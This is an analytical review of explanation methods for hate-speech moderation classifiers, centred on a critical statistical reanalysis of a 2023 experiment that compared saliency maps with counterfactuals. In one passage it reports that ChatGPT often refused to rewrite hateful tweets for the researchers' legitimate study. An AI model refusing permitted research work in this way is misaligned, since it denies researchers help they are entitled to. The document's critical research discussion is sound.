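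The same edit could still be good grounds for an appeal. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model that scored people using their grades, law school admission test results and race. For two black people in the data, the counterfactual combined a higher test result with being white. This is worthless as advice, but it shows that the model's output depends on race. Similarly, the swap from "Marovians" to "Tourists" shows the user that the flag depended on the nationality. It doesn't prove that the classifier is biased, since a rule against hate speech is supposed to treat nationalities differently from tourists. Wachter and colleagues also say that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias.

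Recourse also requires the model to stay the same. A platform that retrains its classifier every week might suggest a wording today and reject it next week. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could promise to grant the better result to anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period, which on a social media platform would mean promising to accept the reworded post. They also recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one. Reading several is reasonable for a user with one removed post, but much less so for a moderator with hundreds to review.

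### The case for saliency maps

No comparable body of philosophy supports saliency maps, and the arguments for them are mostly practical. The simplest is that they add no text. A moderator who sees a 20-word post with a counterfactual must read about 40 words, in two nearly identical sentences, and work out what the difference between them means. With a saliency map, she reads only the 20-word post. She can also see the colours before reading anything, and Nguyen and colleagues consider the format intuitive for people without technical training.

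Highlighting also directs attention to the part of the post that might break a rule. Martens and Provost similarly argue that developers may find a classifier's faults faster by studying short explanations than by reading the documents.

The clearest argument for a difference between saliency maps and counterfactuals is that saliency maps may distress readers less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a reader can look at the few darkest words without relating them to the rest of the sentence, and so take in less of its hateful meaning. In the example, the moderator might notice "Marovians" and "ruin" and decide without dwelling on the claim that they ruin every park. A counterfactual makes this difficult because she has to read both sentences to compare them. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this hypothesis to explain one of their own results and did not test it directly.

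Miller argues that displays of this kind show the causes of a decision but don't explain it. They leave the reader to work out which causes matter and why, and most people can't be expected to do this for a complicated model. The objection is weaker in content moderation than elsewhere, because the moderator can read the post and has to form her own opinion of it anyway.

A more serious problem is that the attention and distress arguments both assume the classifier has found the right words. A moderator who reads only the darkly highlighted words will miss an insult in the pale ones. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) raise this possibility in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. Their highlighting system tended to mark nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so a comment with a missed insult could look just like a clean one.

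### The case for stating a reason

Carton and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt both kinds of explanation. They suggest that the hard part of judging a comment may be predicting how people will take its words, rather than finding the words that could offend. Highlighting does little to connect those words to the verdict. In real moderation, trained moderators also apply a particular community's standards, which vary between communities.

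Suppose a platform bans attacks on people for their nationality but allows criticism of how visitors behave. The post about Marovians might be either. Darkening "Marovians" doesn't show which it is. Swapping the word for "Tourists" helps a little more because it shows that the nationality changed the classifier's decision, but the moderator still has to judge whether it should have changed it.

The problem is worse when no single word is offensive. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who turns down someone's help with an object that is "too heavy for you" and asks for "one of the boys" instead. A saliency map could darken "boys" or "heavy", but neither word is insulting by itself. The BiasX system, which assists moderators, adds a short note identifying the targeted group, women, and the implied stereotype, that women are physically weak. A counterfactual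 that changed "too heavy for you" to "too heavy for me" might lead a thoughtful reader to the same conclusion, but she would have to work it out herself.

Notes can also explain why a post is harmless. For a complaint about constant rain that contains a swear word, the suggested note says that the post uses profanity but expresses no prejudice or hate. A saliency map would probably darken the swear word and make the post look worse.

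Zhang and colleagues think that moderators under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, such as treating a post without slurs as acceptable and a post with swearing as toxic. They want the notes to prompt moderators to reason more deliberately about what a post implies. On this view, the speed of a saliency map is partly a drawback, because looking for bad words is the shortcut they want moderators to avoid.

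Even a BiasX note leaves out the rule that the post breaks. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a post that projects a subtle stereotype might carry a warning, while one that incites violence against a marginalized group would be blocked for everyone. A moderator who knows only the stereotype cannot tell which response is right. No highlight or edit could convey everything in a fuller note on the example, which might read: "This post presents Marovians as destructive by nature, which breaks the rule against demeaning a nationality. It contains no threat, so a warning is enough."

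The main objection is that such a note may have nothing to do with the classifier. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The BiasX notes are closer to justifications, since a person or a language model writes them after reading the post. A justification may be enough for a moderator, but a developer needs a faithful explanation. A well-written but mistaken reason may also persuade people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce biased notes that confirm a moderator's prejudices.

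Ross and colleagues note that free-text reasons can also be contrastive if researchers ask the people writing them why a text has one label instead of another. A moderation note could likewise explain why a post counts as an attack on a nationality rather than as criticism of visitors.

### Where the views disagree about readers

Few of these researchers made explicit forecasts, but their arguments imply different answers to three questions that experiments can settle.

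One test of the three views is whether readers can predict what the classifier will do next. Supporters of counterfactuals would expect people who have studied edits to predict better than people who have studied highlights, especially when a new post differs from a familiar one by only a word or two. Supporters of saliency maps would expect readers to learn which words the classifier reacts to and to predict well on new posts that contain them, but less well when a combination of words decides the label. Those who want a stated reason have little reason to expect an improvement from any of the three formats, because a note about what a post implies helps with prediction only if the classifier responds to that implication.

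The boldest claim in the case for saliency maps is that readers should feel less discomfort with them than with counterfactuals or no explanation. The contrastive theory is about understanding and has no obvious implication for distress. It does imply that contrastive explanations take less mental effort, but that would show up in the workload score. Supporters of counterfactuals can therefore at most expect them not to increase discomfort. A note that spells out an insult makes the insult harder to skim past, so discomfort might stay the same or rise, perhaps most among readers who belong to the targeted group. Supporters of written reasons could accept any increase in exchange for better decisions.

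Counterfactuals should improve moderators' decisions most when the classifier is wrong, because an edit can expose a bad reason for a flag. Saliency maps should make decisions faster, and more accurate as long as they highlight the right words. On the third view, neither will help much with difficult posts, but a correct written reason will, particularly for insults without offensive words and for swearing without malice. Carton and colleagues propose a demanding test, which an explanation passes only if it leads people to overturn the classifier's wrong verdicts more often than its correct ones. An explanation that only made moderators trust the classifier more would fail, even if their accuracy rose because the classifier was usually right.

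## The 2023 hate speech experiment that compared both

Nguyen and colleagues compared saliency maps with counterfactual explanations in the same moderation task and measured both how readers felt and how well they judged. They presented the results in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, and concluded that saliency maps were better overall. The experiment provides some evidence for this, but less than the abstract suggests, and one of the main results doesn't match its own averages.

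The researchers recruited 287 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. To make about half the sample Asian, the researchers ran one recruitment drive only for people registered as Asian and a nearly identical one for people registered as Black, White or "Other". Four people failed at least two attention checks, which left 283 proxy moderators. The published tests imply that 97 saw saliency maps, 93 saw counterfactuals and 93 saw no explanation.

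All participants judged the same 12 tweets in the same order. A classifier had flagged every tweet as "COVID-19 related Asian hate", and participants said whether they agreed. They could answer that the tweet was such hate, that it was hateful but might not mention COVID or Asian people, or that it was not hateful. Participants earned $2.80 for about 14 minutes of work.

Nguyen and colleagues measured discomfort, accuracy, time spent on the tweets, perceived workload and "stereotype activation", the psychological term for a stereotype coming to mind and becoming ready to influence judgement. They didn't ask anyone to predict what the classifier would do with another tweet, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well participants understood the classifier.

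### The tweets and their explanations

The tweets came from COVID-HATE, a Twitter collection assembled for *Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020). Two undergraduates, one of Chinese and one of Indian descent, independently labelled more than 3,000 tweets from the collection as hate, counterspeech (tweets that oppose such hate) or neutral. They agreed on 68 per cent. Their Cohen's kappa for hate was 0.448, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agreed. *Racism is a Virus* calls this moderate and typical of hate speech annotation. He, Ziems and colleagues discarded the tweets on which the two disagreed, so the "correct" answers in the experiment are the shared opinion of two people.

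The participants also worked from a shorter definition than the annotators. The annotators' definition, from He and colleagues, listed the kinds of hostility that counted, including verbal abuse, derogatory language and blame for causing, spreading or hiding COVID-19. Nguyen and colleagues gave participants a single sentence about "intentional opposition or hostility" without that list. A participant could reasonably have judged that a tweet that only assigned blame was not hateful, and been marked wrong.

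The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, with 125 million parameters. Its confidence in all 12 flags was low, and six of them were wrong according to the annotators' labels. Platforms are most likely to send borderline posts like these to a person, but six errors in 12 make the classifier look much worse than one a platform would normally deploy. The results therefore apply to borderline posts with doubtful flags, and might be different for obvious insults.

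LIME produced the saliency maps automatically, but Nguyen and colleagues wrote the counterfactuals by hand after trying two tools. They first tried Polyjuice, but many of its edits changed the meaning of the tweet or made no sense. One edit turned a line about calling the coronavirus the "Chinese virus" into a line about "a real christmas virus". ChatGPT often refused to handle the hateful wording, and when it did produce a counterfactual, the result was too far from the original. Given a crude tweet telling Donald Trump how to scare the virus away, it wrote a measured sentence about how a more proactive approach to the pandemic might have reduced the virus's impact. In their handwritten version of that tweet, the researchers only replaced "chinese virus" with "corona virus".

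The experiment therefore compared a standard tool's raw output with edits that people had carefully composed, which, if anything, should have favoured the counterfactuals. A platform that generated counterfactuals automatically in 2023 would have shown its moderators worse ones.

The three screens differed in more than the explanation. The saliency group saw the same question and tweet as the no-explanation group, with the saliency map beneath them. The counterfactual group saw the tweet, then a sentence saying that a minimal change would flip the prediction, then the edited tweet with the changed words highlighted, and finally the question. They had more to read, much of it the same hateful tweet repeated. If they felt worse than the saliency group, the repetition could be the reason, and another explanation format that repeated the tweet might have the same effect. A platform could avoid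 the repetition by marking the edit inside the original tweet instead of showing the complete counterfactual.

### What they found

The table gives the main results. The d in the first row is calculated from the p-value and the group sizes. The other values of d are as published.

| Measure | Comparison | Averages | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | No explanation vs saliency map | 3.42 vs 1.70 | 0.31 | 0.033 |
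| Stereotype activation | Counterfactual vs no explanation | 0.19 vs 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy | Saliency map vs counterfactual | 47.6% vs 46.5% | 0.34 | 0.022 |
| Discomfort with counterfactuals | Asian vs non-Asian | 4.11 vs 1.74 | 0.43 | 0.045 |
| Time with counterfactuals | Non-Asian vs Asian | 349 s vs 257 s | 0.54 | 0.012 |
| Stereotype activation with saliency maps | Non-Asian vs Asian | 0.17 vs 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.083 |

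Reading the tweets made people in all three groups feel worse, but discomfort rose half as much with saliency maps as with no explanation. The difference was 1.7 points, about what would result if everyone in one group answered one step higher on two of the six feelings, such as "sad" and "angry".

Participants who saw either explanation took longer than those who saw none, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as obvious, since there was more to look at. Overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Asian and non-Asian participants' workload ratings differed significantly in the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.041), but not in either of the other groups.

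In written comments on their mood, 27 participants mentioned discomfort from the tweets, and 14 of them were Asian. Eighteen per cent of Asian participants left a negative comment, against 24 per cent of white participants. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Asian participants who felt discomfort were more reluctant to say so. This conclusion should probably be ignored, because they report in a footnote that their tests on the number of comments found no significant differences between races or conditions.

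When participants explained a decision about a tweet, they usually pointed to a key word, often a racist one, or to the definition they had been given. So they were already looking for the kind of word that a saliency map is meant to highlight.

### The authors' explanations

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a cause for nearly every difference, but their experiment doesn't test any of them. Some of the suggested causes are plausible, while others go far beyond the evidence.

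The simplest explanation for the lower discomfort is the one the paper suggests, that saliency maps let readers skim past the hateful meaning. Eye tracking or a later memory test on the tweets could check this. Distraction would explain the result equally well. Any extra display that gave people something to think about besides the insult might have lowered discomfort, even one with randomly assigned colours.

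The researchers attribute the stereotype activation to edits that flipped the label but left the tweet hateful. One such edit removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that also insulted Chinese people in other words. A participant who learns that the classifier labels the edited tweet as not hateful may conclude that the remaining insult is acceptable. This is a sensible worry, and a follow-up could test it by comparing counterfactuals that remove all the hatefulness with counterfactuals that only flip the label. The researchers also draw an analogy with political psychology, where people who saw images that contradicted a stereotype were more influenced by their racial attitudes than people who saw none. That analogy is looser, because removing a hashtag from a tweet doesn't contradict any stereotype.

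Nguyen and colleagues base their account of accuracy on two separate bodies of research. Psychologists have found that people detect lies better in situations they know well. Nguyen and colleagues extend this to hate speech, arguing that lies and hate speech both often come from bad intent and contain false claims. Their account also assumes that saliency maps feel more familiar than counterfactuals, which they support with an experiment with judges.

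In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting judges in two US states to think aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants before trial. The judges already used the risk assessment tool in their courts, and the study added counterfactuals showing how the tool's recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as one fewer prior conviction. At first the judges took these for real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying that their job was to decide about the person in front of them. Coaching didn't get the judges to use the counterfactuals, and no decision changed.

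The judges never saw saliency maps, so their reaction is a poor basis for a claim about them. Nguyen and colleagues treat the judges' preference for the defendant's actual details as equivalent to a preference for saliency maps, but it is closer to the preference of a moderator who ignores every explanation and reads the tweet. Yacoby and colleagues also suspect that the judges reacted as they did because of their legal training, which crowdworkers lack. That training teaches judges to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, never what would have happened with a different defendant.

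The explanation for Asian participants' discomfort is the most speculative. It draws on an experiment in which people suggested how to make a gay man more comfortable in a bar full of straight men, or a straight man more comfortable in a bar full of gay men. Their answers relied on heterosexual norms. Nguyen and colleagues propose that counterfactuals might similarly bring white norms to mind, which would affect Asian readers more. Asian participants may simply have found it more unpleasant than others did to read an insult against Asian people twice.

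Nguyen and colleagues attribute Asian participants' faster work to experience, since many had learned during the pandemic to recognise hostility towards them. On this account, counterfactuals gave participants nothing familiar to go on, so they had to rely on what they already knew. But participants who saw no explanation also had only their own knowledge to rely on, so the same gap should have appeared among them. The significant gap that the paper reports is in the counterfactual group.

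To explain why counterfactuals did worse in general, the paper cites a critique of methods that generate counterfactuals after a model has been trained. Such methods can produce examples that are unstable or unlike anything in the training data. The critique hardly applies to the counterfactuals in this experiment, because people wrote them.

### The accuracy result

A difference between 47.6 and 46.5 per cent is about one percentage point, or an eighth of a tweet per person. The standard deviations were 10.4 and 10.9 points, so the effect size should be

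d = (47.6 − 46.5) / 10.6 ≈ 0.10

The published d is 0.34. With groups of 97 and 93, a d of 0.10 gives a t of 0.70 and a p-value of about 0.48, but the published t is 2.31, with a p-value of 0.022. With the same standard deviations, the averages would have to differ by about 3.6 points to produce the published result.

There must be a mistake somewhere. One of the averages may contain a typing error, or the test may have used different data. The same calculation reproduces the published results for stereotype activation, and for discomfort with counterfactuals, almost exactly, so the problem seems confined to accuracy. The conference's record of the paper has no correction. Anyone can settle the matter by recomputing the averages from the anonymised participant data that Nguyen and colleagues released. Until someone does, this experiment gives no reliable support to the claim that people judge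 more accurately with saliency maps than with counterfactuals.

Even if the published test is right, the participants' low accuracy is a bigger problem than the difference between groups. Six of the 12 flags were correct, so a participant who always agreed with the classifier, without reading anything, would have scored 50 per cent. Both groups that saw explanations averaged less than that.

A participant who always agreed with the classifier would score six. Rejecting a wrong flag adds one to that score, and rejecting a correct flag takes one away. If the middle answer, "hateful but perhaps not about COVID or Asians", counted as a rejection, an average below six means that participants rejected slightly more correct flags than wrong ones. In that case, both kinds of explanation failed the test that Carton and colleagues proposed.

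The participants may have judged better than that suggests. They had to classify borderline tweets using a shortened definition, and the answer key came from two annotators. With only 12 tweets, one doubtful label can move a participant's score by more than eight points. The tweet about scaring off the "chinese virus" shows the difficulty. Some people regard that name as a slur in itself, while others would see a clumsy joke about a disease. A low score on such tweets might mean poor judgement, or that the participants and the annotators disagreed about what counts as hate speech.

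### Saliency maps against counterfactuals on discomfort

The significant result on discomfort compares saliency maps with no explanation. A platform that has already decided to show explanations needs the comparison between saliency maps and counterfactuals, and the subgroup averages make it possible to work that out. There were 46 Asian and 47 non-Asian participants in the counterfactual group, so its overall average was

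(46 × 4.11 + 47 × 1.74) / 93 ≈ 2.9

The average discomfort score for people who saw counterfactuals was lower than the 3.42 for people who saw no explanation. The difference (d of about 0.09) is far too small to show that counterfactuals ease discomfort, but there is also no sign that they increase it.

Counterfactuals and saliency maps differ by 2.9 − 1.7 = 1.2 points. The standard deviation in both groups is about 5.4 points, which gives a Cohen's d of 0.22 and a p-value of about 0.12. Saliency maps may well be easier on readers than counterfactuals, but this experiment is too small to show it.

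The results for stereotype activation are similar. Combining the Asian and non-Asian averages for saliency maps gives about 0.13, between the 0.10 for no explanation and the 0.19 for counterfactuals. The difference between saliency maps and counterfactuals has a d of about 0.2 and a p-value of about 0.15. So the published averages for discomfort, stereotype activation and accuracy are all better for saliency maps than for counterfactuals, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

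### Did counterfactuals hurt Asian readers more?

With counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.11 points among Asian participants and by 1.74 among non-Asian participants. Nguyen and colleagues report that Asian participants felt worse with counterfactuals than with saliency maps (p = 0.035), while non-Asian participants felt about the same with either. They infer that a platform whose moderators all belong to the targeted group should avoid counterfactuals.

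Asian readers might find anti-Asian tweets more upsetting whatever appears beside them. If counterfactuals are the cause, the gap between the two groups of readers must be larger with counterfactuals than with saliency maps or no explanation. Researchers test this with an interaction, which measures the difference between the gaps. Finding a significant gap under one condition but not another is not enough, because two gaps of nearly the same size can have p-values on either side of 0.05.

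Nguyen and colleagues report no interaction test for discomfort, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If scores varied by a similar amount in every group, the p-value of 0.035 implies that average discomfort with saliency maps was about 1.8 for Asian participants and 1.6 for the others. The racial gap would then be about 2.4 points with counterfactuals and 0.2 or 0.3 with saliency maps, a difference of about 2.1 points. However, each average comes from fewer than 50 people, and the p-value for the interaction is roughly 0.2. The data are consistent both with counterfactuals being harder on the targeted group and with the type of explanation making no difference to the gap.

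The claim about workload has the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that making explanations mandatory might reduce the racial difference in workload, because that difference was significant without explanations but not with them. They would have to compare the sizes of the two differences to know.

Nguyen and colleagues extrapolate most from the finding on time. With counterfactuals, Asian participants took about 21 seconds per tweet and the others about 29. A platform could save money by sending anti-Asian posts to Asian moderators, who would then suffer more discomfort. Nguyen and colleagues raise the possibility of fining platforms that do this, and suggest that moderators of other races might take such posts. Platforms do have this incentive if the finding holds. But "Asian" here covers everyone who chose that box on Prolific, including people with family from India as well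 as China, and most of the quoted tweets are about China. Moderators are also employees who do this all day, and after a few months practice may affect their speed more than background does. Assigning work by race would require much firmer evidence than two comparisons within a group of 93 crowdworkers.

### Individual unfairness

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether similar people had similar experiences. They call a condition individually unfair if two people with much the same background come out of it with very different scores. To measure similarity, they gave participants nine multiple-choice questions, on matters such as whether they had been victims of hate speech, how long they had spent in Asia and how necessary they thought content moderation was. The distance between two people is the average difference in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pair, A and B, the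 measure is

unfairness(A, B) = [1 − distance(A, B)] × |score(A) − score(B)|

A pair of people at a distance of 0.1 with discomfort scores of 2 and 7 would have an unfairness of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the unfairness of the k most similar pairs in each condition and compared the conditions. They did this for values of k from 100 to 4,000.

Both types of explanation reduced individual unfairness for discomfort, saliency maps more than counterfactuals. They also increased stereotype activation, and counterfactuals did so more. Both increased workload and time, with no consistent difference between them.

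These results are much weaker than they appear. A group of 93 people contains only 4,278 possible pairs, so at k = 4,000 the "most similar" pairs include nearly all of them. Weighting the pairs by distance still has some effect, but the measure mostly reflects how widely scores vary within a group. The spread in stereotype activation was 0.34 with counterfactuals and 0.20 with no explanation, which would produce the reported difference even if background were irrelevant. The results for discomfort and stereotype activation also appeared only at the larger values of k. Among the 100 most similar pairs, where the idea of treating similar people alike applies best, neither measure differed significantly between conditions.

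The tests also count the same people many times, since the 4,000 pairs come from 93 people and each person appears in about 86 pairs on average. One unusually upset participant would make dozens of pairs look unfair, but a standard t-test treats each pair as new evidence, which makes the p-values far too small. Nguyen and colleagues present the agreement between this analysis and their racial comparisons as strengthening their case. The agreement adds little, because both analyses use the same scores from the same people and this one's p-values are too small.

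### What the stereotype questions measured

To measure stereotype activation, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The statements were that the world needs an apology from President Xi and the Chinese Communist Party, that the party uses cameras to spy on innocent Chinese people, and that dogs, cats and horses are victims of bad eating habits in China and South Korea.

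Only the third describes the habits of a people. The first two are about a government, and the one on surveillance sympathises with Chinese citizens. A human rights activist from Hong Kong might strongly agree with both. He et al., who supplied the tweets, made this distinction in their definition of hate. They count saying that China let the pandemic get out of hand as criticism, but saying that this is typical of the Chinese as hate, because it treats Chinese people as a type.

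Random assignment should have spread political opinions evenly across the groups, so the questionnaire's wording doesn't by itself explain why the counterfactual group scored higher. But it does change what the higher score means. Reading tweets about the "Chinese virus" twice might make people angrier at the Chinese government without making them think worse of Chinese people, and that anger would still count as stereotype activation on this questionnaire. The stereotype interpretation would be much more convincing if a breakdown by statement showed that the increase came from the one about eating habits.

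Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the subgroup in which counterfactuals increased stereotype activation most, using a machine learning method that splits the sample by several characteristics at once. The method identified older women. Such a search nearly always finds some subgroup with a larger effect, and few of the 93 people who saw counterfactuals can have been older women, so this finding is at most a hypothesis to test in a new sample.

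### How many tests, and how many people

With five measures and three conditions, there are 15 comparisons between pairs of conditions. Comparing Asian with non-Asian participants within each condition adds another 15. Beyond these 30 tests, Nguyen and colleagues also compared conditions separately for each race on discomfort. If neither explanations nor race had any effect, and the tests were independent, we would expect one or two of the 30 to give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

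They report six such results among the 30, not counting the longer times with explanations, or five without the doubtful one on accuracy. That is more than luck would usually produce, so some of the effects are probably real, but nobody can tell which. The Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would set the threshold at 0.0017, and the smallest reported p-value is 0.012. Even a lenient correction, for only the three comparisons between conditions on discomfort, would set it at 0.017, and the main result's p-value is 0.033. A team that had named that comparison in advance as its main question would not need to correct it.

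Small samples can also make significant results misleading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, among the threats to such trials, because it leads researchers to miss some effects and overestimate those they detect. With about 95 people per group in this experiment, a difference must have a d of at least 0.29 to be significant. If the true effect of saliency maps on discomfort is 0.2, the experiment would usually miss it, and any significant estimate would be about one and a half times the true size. The observed effect of 0.31 is only just above the 0.29 minimum. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.60, and the true effect is more likely to be in the lower half of that range than the upper.

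The difference between saliency maps and counterfactuals was smaller still, with a d of 0.22. If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size had about one chance in three of finding it. The usual target is an 80 per cent chance, and the number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.22² ≈ 324

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. So about 320 people per group would be enough, more than three times as many as took part. Paying two groups of that size $2.80 per person would cost about $1,800, which is cheap for research with people. If the true effect is half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people.

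Testing whether counterfactuals are worse for Asian readers in particular is harder, because the test combines four averages and their uncertainties add up. A study would need about 800 people to detect a difference between gaps as large as the one estimated above, with about 200 Asian and 200 non-Asian participants seeing each kind of explanation.

All 283 participants saw the same 12 tweets in the same order. A larger sample would measure reactions to these tweets more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether those reactions carry over to other tweets. The fixed order also makes it impossible to separate the effect of a late tweet from tiredness or irritation with the earlier ones.

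The tutorial also gave the saliency map its technical name but didn't name the counterfactual, a slip that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier research had found that people are more satisfied with an explanation when it has a scientific-sounding name. Nguyen and colleagues think the effect on their results may have been small, and a name seems unlikely to make hateful tweets much less upsetting. But an effect of 0.2 is also small, and participants who felt that a proper technique was helping them might have ended the session in a slightly better mood. A new experiment could easily name both or neither.

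No one seems to have run that experiment. *Selected Works-In-Progress*, the online publication list of Xu, one of the two lead authors, includes the paper and its code but no follow-up. Xu and Nguyen's later work together on fairness includes a study of tools that predict reoffending. The most similar moderation experiment, by Park and colleagues, softened the hateful text itself and did not compare explanations. No one appears to have published a reanalysis of the released data, although checking the accuracy figures would take an afternoon.

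## Whether readers can predict the classifier afterwards

Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict what the classifier would do with a new tweet, so any evidence that explanations help people understand a classifier must come from other experiments. Most of the experiments on text are small, and nearly all tested highlights or written reasons without counterfactuals. The larger experiments that compare counterfactual and saliency explanations used tabular data, such as loan applications, where a counterfactual changes a number instead of a word.

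### What a fair test has to rule out

Simulation tests ask people to predict the classifier's output, either on new inputs (the forward test) or on an edited version of an input whose output they already know (the counterfactual test). People learn about a classifier just by seeing examples with their labels. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 63 per cent of the outputs on film reviews before they had seen any explanation. If people who had studied saliency maps got 65 per cent right, they would be 15 points better than guessing, but only 2 of those points would be a benefit of the maps.

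Balancing right and wrong outputs stops people from succeeding by judging the posts themselves. But if most edits in the counterfactual test don't change the label, a participant who always answers "same as before" will still do well without understanding the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the edited inputs so that each had an even chance of keeping its label.

Participants also had to answer every item, because otherwise a very narrow explanation could seem excellent. "The classifier flags any post containing 'Marovians'" might be perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help readers predict what happens to posts without the word, and people who could skip those posts would score close to 100 per cent.

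### Film reviews

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected more than 2,100 predictions from them. Two of the five methods they tested match the explanations compared here. LIME listed five words with their weights. Decision Boundary produced a counterfactual and showed the last few edits leading to it, with the model's score after each one. The other three were Anchor, which gives if-then rules; Prototype, which shows a similar training example; and a composite of the other four methods. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

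| Method | Change in accuracy: film reviews | Change in accuracy: income data | Average rating: film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 |

The changes are in percentage points. Only LIME's improvement on the income data, a table of facts about individuals, was statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of test, Prototype also improved accuracy in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). On text, no method clearly improved accuracy in both tests. Neither significant result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 20 comparisons.

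LIME did 2.9 points better than the counterfactuals on film reviews. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −13 to +19 points for that difference. Some conditions had as few as three complete tests, so either explanation could be much better than the other. The experiment is still one of the few tests of prediction to include both kinds of explanation for text.

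Readers' ratings did not reliably predict which explanations helped them. On the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal note that this does not prove there is no relationship. Still, it is a good reason to discount satisfaction scores as evidence that readers understand a classifier, including the high scores Wang and colleagues reported for their edits.

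One test item shows how both kinds of explanation can fail to help a reader predict the model's output. The model had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its output when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid"; the correct answer was negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. The counterfactual was a different negative sentence, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet". Readers could not tell from it whether the model would treat "teary" like "sappy" or like "bittersweet". After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

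LIME did better on a review that called a film bad but said it had "a funny moment or two". It showed that "funny" and "moment" pushed the model towards a positive label, and the edit kept both words. Five of the six participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations correctly predicted that the label would stay the same, compared with three of six before. Six people are too few to prove anything, but the example fits the expectation that highlights help most when individual words decide the label.

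The forward test also partly measured memory, because participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

### Editing fake hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced the memory problem by giving participants a test item after every two training items. It also added a task in which participants, after guessing the classifier's output, edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence in its label and watched the confidence change as they typed. They had three minutes per text and were not allowed to change the reviewer's opinion of the hotel.

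The classifiers distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with almost 90 per cent accuracy, while people are right only about 60 per cent of the time. Participants therefore had few opinions of their own to confuse with the classifier's behaviour. Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews, with or without highlights, and 10 test reviews without them. The results for the BERT classifier were as follows.

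| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence at test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the classifier's output. Integrated Gradients helped people edit reviews to change the classifier's prediction while the highlights were on the screen. They succeeded with 24 per cent of reviews, compared with 15 per cent without an explanation, but this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. LIME didn't help at either stage.

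The explanations that worked best came from a second, simpler classifier. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 more hotel reviews, and it gave the same label as BERT 88 per cent of the time. They used its word weights as highlights, and for one group they added a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. The group with the list did significantly better at test than the group without explanations. The benefit of the highlights alone fell just short of significance.

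LIME and Integrated Gradients describe how BERT treated one review, and readers have to work out what also applies to the next. The word list describes BERT's general behaviour, so people could use it on any review. At test, 18 per cent of the words they inserted came from the list.

But people with the list were no better at predicting BERT's output. They had learned which words affect the classification and in which direction, but not how those effects combine. Arora and colleagues expected something like this, and cite an experiment in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight. A 20-word post has many more than eight features that can affect a classifier's output. A similar list for a hate speech classifier could show developers its suspicious associations, but on this evidence it would not help moderators predict which posts it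 would flag.

The experiment by Arora and colleagues is relevant to counterfactual explanations, although it didn't test them. All participants, including those without highlights, made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw how each one affected the classifier's output. They saw about 225 different texts over the session, many of them near copies of one another. The group without highlights still predicted only 57 per cent of outputs. This is weak evidence against the idea that people quickly learn a classifier's boundary by seeing edits on either side of it, because no group worked without the editing tool and the score includes guesses from early in the session. A classifier that reacts to slurs should also be easier to learn than one that reacts to subtle signs of a fake review.

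### Explanations written by language models

Those experiments were done when BERT was a typical classifier. A language model can now label a post and explain why, and studies from 2026 examine whether such explanations help anyone predict what the model will do next.

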